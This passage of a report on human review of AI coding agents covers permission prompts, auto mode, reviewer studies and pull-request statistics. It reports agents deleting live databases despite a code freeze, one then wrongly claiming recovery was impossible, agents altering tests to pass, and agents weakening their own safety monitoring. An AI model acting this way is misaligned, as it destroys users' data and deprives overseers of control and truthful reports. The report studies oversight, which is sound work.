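A developer's agent might keep asking for permission to run a test script written in Python. After the tenth request, the developer adds a rule that allows every command beginning with "python", intending only to stop the requests about the test script. But a Python command can delete files, change a database or send data to a stranger, so the rule allows nearly anything the agent might do and removes most of the checkpoint.

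Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allow any shell command outright, and another 43 percent have rules for Python and similar programs, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. It does not specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who has written a rule has one that permits nearly everything.

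Other users switch the prompts off more directly. Some 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The second figure is more informative because the first combines people who made one narrow exception with people who turned everything off, but it measures sessions, so heavy users count for more. Anthropic is best placed to collect these figures, but it published them in support of replacing the prompts, which gave it an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly.

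A team leader may not know any of this, since each developer chooses their own settings. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, found that an agent's autonomy depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Two colleagues working under the same procedure may therefore have quite different checkpoints.

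*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the live parts from those that were safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it destroyed the live site's network and services, along with a database that held years of course material.

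Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and that, by letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. A person made the original mistake, but someone who had read a list of what the agent was about to delete would have had a good chance of noticing it.

### A supplier changes the default

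A supplier can change how its product asks for approval without the user doing anything, whereas users who widen their own permissions at least have to click something.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier, rather than a person, reviews each action. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

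Most of these actions no longer reach a person, so they no longer pass through a checkpoint as defined here. Anthropic argues that the classifier stopped more dangerous commands in tests than people did when they clicked through prompts.

A company's procedure might state that developers approve each command an agent runs. That would have been roughly true on August 13, but a day later it would have been false for any new session on those plans where neither the developer nor an administrator had chosen a setting. Nobody at the company would have decided this, although Anthropic had announced the change and put a notice in the product. A developer who sees the notice is probably not the person who maintains the procedure, and may not know that the procedure mentions prompts.

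The change added a check for some users. Auto mode sets aside allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including the Python rule in the earlier example, so commands that used to run unexamined now go through the classifier. Users who had been reading the prompts lost a check. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but people who accept a new default may not read that advice.

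The first change did not apply to Enterprise customers or to people who use the model through Anthropic's API or cloud partners. They had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to consider the change, though Anthropic planned to extend the default to them too. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations.

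### Acting with an engineer's credentials

Many organizations have a two-person rule for risky changes, where one person makes the change and another approves it. In software, the rule often depends on accounts and permissions. An engineer's account can propose a change to a live system, but only a colleague's account can release it.

A checkpoint can fail if the engineer's account can do more than the procedure assumes. Engineers often have broad access for emergencies, and custom rather than software keeps them from using it on ordinary days. An agent that runs under the engineer's account gets the same access. It may not have been told about the custom, and the system accepts its changes because the login is valid. A related problem arises when an agent proposes a change under its own account and the engineer who requested the change approves it. The record then shows two parties, even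 though only one person was involved.

An incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, appears to have followed the first pattern. In mid-December 2025, customers in one region in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. Amazon acknowledges the outage and that an AI tool was involved, but calls the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

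The rest is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

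Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

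The two sides also disagree about a second event. The Financial Times reported that another of Amazon's AI tools, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that the disruption affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so something apparently did happen.

The argument about blame makes little difference to the two-person rule, because on either account one engineer's role was enough to change a live system. Amazon is right that the engineer could have done the same damage by hand. However, an engineer who has to type a command that deletes a live environment must at least think of doing so, and many would ask a colleague first. It is unclear whether Kiro asked for permission and the engineer granted it, or whether Kiro never asked. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times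 that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that it never asked, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

The Stack noted that AWS did not say who counts as a peer under its new peer review rule, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If it covers only what people do themselves, an agent using an engineer's account could still act without review.

### Amazon's retail outages

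The facts are harder to establish for the outages at Amazon's retail business a few months later. In early March 2026, the shopping website suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that one lasted six hours, during which shoppers could not check out, view prices or open their accounts. Amazon agrees that there were several outages within a week, and says they were unrelated to one another.

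Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

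The newspaper also reported that Amazon would now require a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, this would have turned experienced developers into filters for machine-written code.

Amazon denied this, telling Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such a sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own post, Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false and said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Managers may have discussed a rule that the company never adopted, but the public record is inconclusive. An internal message obtained by CNBC refers to adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site, but that phrase could mean many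 things.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Even if all of this is true, the case shows how a tool can bypass an informal checkpoint that engineers rely on, which is judging whether a document is current. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or a reference to a system that the company retired last year, but one who receives an answer based on the page may see neither. The engineer still decided what to do, but the tool had combined finding the source, judging it and extracting the advice into a single step.

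Amazon adds that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. A limit on how far one engineer's change could spread might have kept the incident small, even with the wrong advice.

### An agent writes its own tests

An automated test usually starts with a human checkpoint, when someone decides what the program should do and writes a test for it. The test itself is not a human checkpoint, because it runs without a person judging the work, but reviewers later rely on the result. When all the tests pass, a reviewer will reasonably spend less time on whether the code works and more on whether it is clear and belongs in the product.

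An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each. Suppose an alarm should sound when the pressure in a tank reaches 10 bar absolute (measured from a vacuum), but the agent reads the figure as gauge pressure (measured from the surrounding atmosphere). The alarm will sound at a pressure about 1 bar too high. If the agent writes a test from the same misreading, the test will check that the alarm sounds at 10 bar gauge, and it will pass. The aircraft software rule that someone other than the code's author should write the detailed tests guards against this kind of error.

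An agent can also edit an existing test. It can make a failing test pass by correcting the code or by changing the result the test expects. Changing the expected result is sometimes right, because new requirements can make an old test wrong. But in a large pull request, a reviewer may see the edit as just another changed line. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to watch for such changes.

The available studies provide more evidence on how much agents test than on how often their tests are wrong. Moran (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests, mostly in Python, from five coding agents in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. When the agents changed code that already had test files, they also changed tests only 49.6 percent of the time.

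The existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in the Java projects but only 27.0 percent in the Python projects. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. In those cases, any tests the agent wrote for its changes may have been the only automated evidence the reviewer had. If the agent wrote none, a passing result was very little evidence that the change worked.

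Some evidence suggests that agents don't routinely tamper with tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which 43 percent of pull requests made with agents included tests, compared with 40 percent of those made by people. When test code changed together with product code, agents' odds of adding tests were 1.79 times those of people, who more often modified or deleted existing tests. The comparison looked at whole test files, so it could have missed changes to individual tests within them. Still, agents probably add tests that repeat their own misunderstandings more often than they weaken tests that people wrote.

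Even good tests cover only part of what a reviewer judges. Nolan cites research by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on AI-written solutions to a well-known coding benchmark. Human reviewers would have rejected about half of those that passed because their quality was inadequate.

### An instruction to stop, with nothing to enforce it

People often set a hold point for an agent by writing an instruction such as "do not change anything until I approve", and assume the agent will wait.

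The instruction becomes part of the text the model receives. It makes the model less likely to propose a change, but if the model proposes one anyway, the surrounding software will execute it as long as the agent has access. Restricting that access, for example by giving the agent a database account that can read data but not alter it, would block the change even if the model proposed it.

Long tasks make written instructions less dependable. *MarkovSim* explains that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, while the history of a task keeps growing. The software around the model must eventually drop or condense some of that history. An instruction from the first few minutes could then lose its details or disappear, unless the software repeats it.

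The best-known case of an ignored instruction happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the live system was not to be changed, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

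The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin tried it regardless and got the data back.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, which he called unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. Many news stories repeated this explanation, but it deserves less weight because a model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what led to its earlier output, and this agent had already been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

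Whatever made the model propose the deletion, the agent had access to the live database while doing development work, and the freeze was only an instruction. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a user's freeze no longer has to depend entirely on the model following it. The company also improved its tools for undoing changes and began work on a mode for planning with the agent without putting users' software at risk.

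An agent may also mistake an instruction for permission that nobody meant to give. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

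## How closely do people check what agents do?

Even when an agent's work reaches a person in time, the checkpoint stops an error only if that person notices it. Researchers have measured this mostly in software, where permission prompts and pull requests leave countable records.

The measurements concern coverage, which is the share of an agent's actions or changes that any person looks at, and attention, which is how carefully that person looks. A team can have full coverage and very little attention, for instance if someone opens every pull request and approves it after reading the title. The detection rate is the best measure of attention, but most studies count something easier, such as approvals or comments.

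### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Anthropic ran the most direct test of attention before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

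The dangerous command was planted deliberately, so the study can measure how often testers caught it. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, or 13.6 percent, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

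| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one command in ten got past both. Having these testers review the commands the checker let through would have stopped only six more.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, with refusals falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

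The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. A developer at work has more at stake and a better idea of which commands make sense, and could well do better. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and harmful commands in real projects are often less obvious than the ones in the test. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better.

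For these reasons, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their own work. But even if the true share were three times as high, developers would still approve about six dangerous commands in ten.

Reports from real projects suggest that many prompts fail simply because nobody reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no prompt to read. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't show how often review works.

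### What an approval rate can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. Suppose users ought to refuse 10 of every 1,000 prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them, and someone who never reads a prompt would approve 100 percent. These two reviewers differ by only one percentage point, and both approve more than real users do. A reviewer who was as attentive as Anthropic's testers and never refused a harmless request would approve 99.9 percent.

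Judging attention from the approval rate requires knowing how many requests should have been refused, and Anthropic does not give that number. The seeded command avoids this problem because everyone agrees it should have been refused.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything automatically. But plans come up less often than commands, are written in ordinary language, and contain choices on which the user may have an opinion. Rejecting a plan can also just be a way to ask for a revision. The gap between 3 percent and 39 percent therefore probably reflects both closer reading and more things to object to.

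### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate.

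Most of these practitioners said they adjust their attention to the risk, with 76.6 percent checking more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent when a request is unexpected. If they do, approving routine requests quickly is a sensible way to save effort for the ones that matter. The tester study gives some reason to doubt that they do, since most testers let through a command that should have stood out. But the two groups are different, and the testers may have cared less.

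*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services.

Sixty-five of the 203 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did. This worrying result is some of the only evidence on people whose work resembles the safety-critical disciplines.

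Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers check more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

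Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking closely, including destructive commands. Inspecting diffs may make developers more careful, or developers who are already careful may be more likely to inspect them.

These results depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete forms, rushed answers and suspected bots. The percentages are best read as describing these respondents, and the differences between groups as hypotheses for better studies to test.

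### Watching instead of approving

Some users stop approving individual actions and supervise the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code usage records and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting. If they had just stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

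This reading is plausible, but other readings also fit the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction no matter how closely anyone watches. Everyone also started on manual approval at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval is people changing a setting they never wanted. The study's figures on automatic approval cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day, so the most experienced users in the study are unusually heavy users.

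An interruption is also a different kind of check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's model sorted the reasons, so these shares are approximate. Similarly, about 65 percent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

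Interrupting an agent works well when it has chosen a poor approach, because the user loses only a few minutes of work, but a deletion may finish before the user has read the line describing it. Extra interruptions therefore make up for some of the lost approvals, but not for approvals of irreversible steps.

Watching agents also gets harder as they run for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among customers who connect Anthropic's models to their own software, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the records sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

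Fewer interventions can also mean that agents need less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As with approvals, we can learn little from the number of interventions without knowing how many the work needed.

### How many pull requests does anyone review?

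Public pull requests show some of what happened to an agent's code. Several studies use the same collection, AIDev, which includes 33,596 pull requests that coding agents wrote for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity).

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of these requests had no recorded review and another 23 percent were reviewed only by AI tools. The remaining 16 percent had some visible human participation.

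When the researchers compared agents' and people's requests in the same projects, however, the agents' requests were slightly more likely to get a review, at 71 percent against 65 percent. AI tools did most of these reviews without a person. People took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. So the 61 percent depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. The paper's counts imply that about 74 percent of agents' requests in the other projects had no recorded review.

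Even where people took part equally often, their comments differed. About 26 percent of their comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on people's requests. Such an instruction may or may not follow a careful reading of the code.

How closely people check an agent's request depends heavily on whether it comes from the agent's own account or from the account of the person who used the agent. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found that of the requests that people opened with an agent's help and then merged, 79 percent had no comment or review from anyone else. For ordinary human requests in the same projects, the figure was about 20 percent. Of the requests that agents opened from their own accounts, only about 1 percent closed without human feedback.

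This is probably partly because the developer who started the agent counts as an outside reviewer in one case and as the author in the other. The tasks may differ too. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy changes that need little discussion, but did not test this.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the same account had submitted and merged 77.5 percent of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6 percent of people's. A request submitted and merged by the same account doesn't meet even the UK's category 0 check for bridges, unless someone else looked at the code without leaving a comment. The high figure for people suggests that many software projects lacked an independent check even before they used agents.

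*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed pull requests over a longer period. The researchers sampled 3,000 projects that had requests from both agents and people, and retrieved 2,860 of them. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, close to the share for people's requests, which held steady at about 14 percent.

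In projects that merged some requests without review, the share of agents' work that went unreviewed was 69 percent for tests, 41 percent for reorganizing existing code and 25 percent for bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think teams were deciding what to review by judging which changes were risky. If so, the teams may underrate the risk in tests, since later reviewers rely on test results.

The researchers also found that agents' requests were merged faster than people's. In May 2025, half of the ag
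requests that were merged went through within about 20 minutes. By early 2026, the median time to merge was two to three hours, compared with about eight for people's requests. Twenty minutes leaves a colleague little time to find a request, let alone study it, although the person who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the request.

### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

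People can review a larger share of agents' work while each review gets worse. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews of agent-written requests in AIDev. The reviews spanned about seven months in 2025 and came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests.

The reviewers approved more often as they gained experience, going from 27.9 percent of the time in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. Reviewers also asked for changes about half as often, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22 percent, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, while 28 percent came to approve less often.

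Yu and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The agents' requests did not get smaller over the period. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general, since approval of people's requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which the researchers see as a sign of habituation.

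The last argument is weaker than it looks, because better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less, even if they read just as carefully. The researchers didn't measure code quality, and they say the agents may have improved, since all the main ones received updates that year. The median time from opening a request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have read more slowly, but it's more likely that requests waited longer in a queue.

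Other studies suggest that people take some extra care with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion when AI had generated the code. This could reflect closer reading or worse code, and the analysis leaves out pull requests that nobody discussed.

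Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, to avoid differences in quality between human and AI code, but some passages were falsely labeled as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at labeled passages for longer, up to 60 percent longer for the more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed.

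This is good evidence that reviewers don't automatically relax when they think a machine wrote the code. But the participants were in a laboratory with nothing else to do, and they had seen only a few labelled passages, so they had little chance to become habituated. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time led participants to notice more errors.

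### Why the studies disagree

The published figures for unreviewed work by agents run from about 2 percent to 79 percent, depending on how researchers count.

| Study and group of requests | What counts as a review | Agents' work without one | People's work without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | Any recorded review, including by an AI tool | 61% | Not measured |
| Duma and colleagues, shared projects | Same | 29% | 35% |
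| Gao and colleagues, merged, opened by a person using an agent | Feedback from a person other than the opener | 79% | 20% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged, opened by an agent's account | Same | 2% | 20% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, mid-2025 | Any human review, including by whoever ran the agent | Over 50% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, February 2026 | Same | About 12% | About 14% |

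The measured level of review depends most on how the developer who ran the agent is counted. Agarwal and colleagues sorted requests by who took part in the review and averaged the results across projects. Nobody reviewed 34.5 percent of the agents' requests, only the person who ran the agent reviewed 40.1 percent, and at least one other person took part in reviewing 25.4 percent. For people's requests, nobody reviewed 30.5 percent, only the author reviewed 21.5 percent, and someone else took part in reviewing 48 percent.

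The rate of independent review for agents' requests depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as the author or as a reviewer. If the agent is treated as a tool, that person is the author, and only 25.4 percent of the requests had an independent reviewer, about half the 48 percent for people. If the agent is treated as the author, the 40.1 percent of requests reviewed only by the person who ran it also count, which raises the rate to 65.5 percent, well above the rate for people.

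The stricter count is safer for most engineering purposes. The person who ran the agent wrote the request, may have approved the plan, and wants the task finished. They can find errors in the code, but they will have trouble noticing a mistake in their own instructions.

The apparent conflict between the high AIDev figures and the later 12 percent is partly due to a difference in dates. The reviews that Yu and colleagues studied end in July 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues also found that over half of agents' merged requests went unreviewed around then. The set of projects using agents was changing quickly too. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Projects that adopted agents later may have had stricter review habits to begin with, in which case the average would improve even if no team changed its behaviour.

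OpenAI's Codex also dominates the AIDev sample, having written 21,799 of the 33,596 requests, nearly two-thirds. The habits of its early users therefore strongly affect figures for the whole collection, such as the 61 percent. The mix is different in Yu and colleagues' study, where far more of the repeat reviewers dealt with GitHub Copilot than with Codex. Still, studies that draw on the same collection do not independently confirm one another.

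Finally, GitHub records only some kinds of checking. Duma and colleagues would count no review if a developer read every line privately and merged without commenting, but would count one if a developer glanced at the code and wrote "looks good to me". Companies' private projects, where most professional engineering takes place, are not in the data.

Agarwal and colleagues present their falling unreviewed share as running opposite to the habituation that Yu and colleagues found. Yet the two results can both be true, because one describes coverage and the other, more loosely, attention. Suppose that coverage rises from 50 percent to 88 percent while the detection rate in each review falls by 22 percent, as the comments did. The share of errors that someone notices would still grow by more than a third:

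(0.88 × 0.78) / 0.50 ≈ 1.37

This is only an illustration, because reviewers can comment less without catching fewer errors, and the two studies cover different months. Together, the repository studies give fairly good evidence that review coverage of agents' public pull requests improved between mid-2025 and early 2026. They give much weaker evidence about how much attention reviewers paid, and none of them measured how many errors reviewers missed.

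### Is there anything comparable outside software?

In the closest experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday errands such as email, travel and purchases (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Each participant saw the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. A second set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and a third relied on an automated reviewer.

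People who reviewed each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions than people who set rules (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 32 points). Based on the paper's counts, those who reviewed each action blocked roughly 60 percent, and those who set rules blocked roughly 40 percent. The people who set rules mostly chose "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

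The 60 percent for Yan's participants is far better than the 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were quite different. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they had practised on examples first. More than a third of the actions they saw were excessive, whereas each of Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

People generally miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 laboratory study modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed about 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Someone reviewing an agent that rarely makes serious mistakes is also looking for something rare. As the agent improves, the reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though fewer reach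 the product.

There seems to be no comparable measurement of how often engineers notice an agent's errors in structural, mechanical, process, nuclear, aerospace, automotive or chip engineering. Trials in these fields, such as the one at GKN, have mostly tested the agent rather than the people checking it.

Applying the software figures to an engineer checking a stress report would be a guess. The engineer might do better, because reading the report is the whole task rather than an interruption, and because signing it carries personal liability. But Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to test, since a developer can run the code and see whether it works. An engineer can't test an analysis by loading the bridge, and may need nearly as much expertise to check the analysis as to produce it.

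## How does reviewing change, and can reviewers keep their skill?

Checking an analysis takes expertise, which most engineers gained by producing analyses themselves. Agents change what arrives for review, and they also take over much of the work that taught engineers to review.

### What is different about an agent's work

The most obvious change is that there are more pull requests to review. OpenAI's Codex opened over 400,000 on GitHub within two months of its release, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. A reviewer who has ten hours a week for 20 requests can spend half an hour on each. If agents triple the number of requests, that falls to ten minutes, unless the reviewer takes time from other work.

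An agent's work also tends to look finished. When a person works in a hurry, it often shows in vague names or a half-labelled diagram, and reviewers learn to look harder at those places. A language model can produce tidy code and well-organized reports even when the choices behind them are unsound, so reviewers can't rely on sloppiness to show them where the problems are.

Finally, no human author can explain the choices. An engineer who wonders why a colleague's model has a rigid joint can ask the colleague, who may have a good reason or may realize it was a mistake. The person who ran an agent knows what they requested, but often not why the agent did it that way. The reviewer can ask the agent, but its answer may sound plausible without being the real reason, as in the Replit case, where the agent claimed to have panicked. Written records may not help much either, since Agarwal and colleagues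 cite research in which agents' notes on their changes described what changed better than why.

### A theory of how review weakens

Agarwal and colleagues tried to work out how these differences affect review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads about code review and used language models to label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100. From these labels, they built a causal diagram, mostly by hand. It has 26 constructs, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them. For 64 of these relationships, the diagram shows whether an increase in one construct raises or lowers the other. Practitioners disagree about the other three, two of which concern automated review.

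When reviewers have more to read, they examine each change less thoroughly, so they find fewer errors. If the load stays high, they also become less willing to do the job well. A team can spend more time on review, but many developers enjoy reviewing less than programming, and the extra hours take time away from the programming that keeps their skills up.

When code looks clean and conventional, reviewers assume it is safe and read it less closely. They read more closely when they are skeptical, and people become more skeptical when they see an AI tool give different results from one run to the next. One practitioner described treating AI code like the work of a very confident but only moderately competent junior developer.

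Even a reviewer who tries hard will struggle to judge whether a program is correct if nobody recorded the reasons behind it. Suppose an agent writes a program that shuts down a pump after 30 seconds of low flow. The reviewer can confirm that the program waits 30 seconds. But if nobody recorded whether that figure came from a calculation or was a common default, the reviewer has to work out the reason or accept the number.

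Shallow review and missing intent both add to comprehension debt. A team that merges changes without understanding them knows its own product less well, which makes the next change harder to review. Reviewers who skim also get less practice at finding subtle errors. This cycle can also reverse, because skeptical reviewers who read closely get better at reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that the outcome depends more on the team's expertise and how it organizes review than on AI itself.

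They call this a proposed theory and have not tested it. They based it on practitioners' public posts, which over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI tools may have written some of the posts. Another team could have drawn the diagram differently. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, participants spent longer on code labelled as AI-written, which gives some support to the link between skepticism and closer reading. Most of the other links still need to be measured.

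### Judging intent instead of reading details

Some teams respond to the volume of changes by leaving line-by-line checking to automated tools, while reviewers ask whether a change does what the product needs and fits the overall design. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer in a Microsoft survey who described the new role as "defining intent and reviewing the agent's reasoning and results".

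There is a good case for this, because human attention is scarce and automated checks are often worst at finding errors of intent. In the earlier bracket example, asking what load the bracket had to carry would have been more useful than checking every figure in the report.

Agarwal and colleagues predict more comprehension debt, even among reviewers who pay close attention, because nobody is building an understanding of the details. One practitioner compared this kind of review to tasting a dish without checking the recipe.

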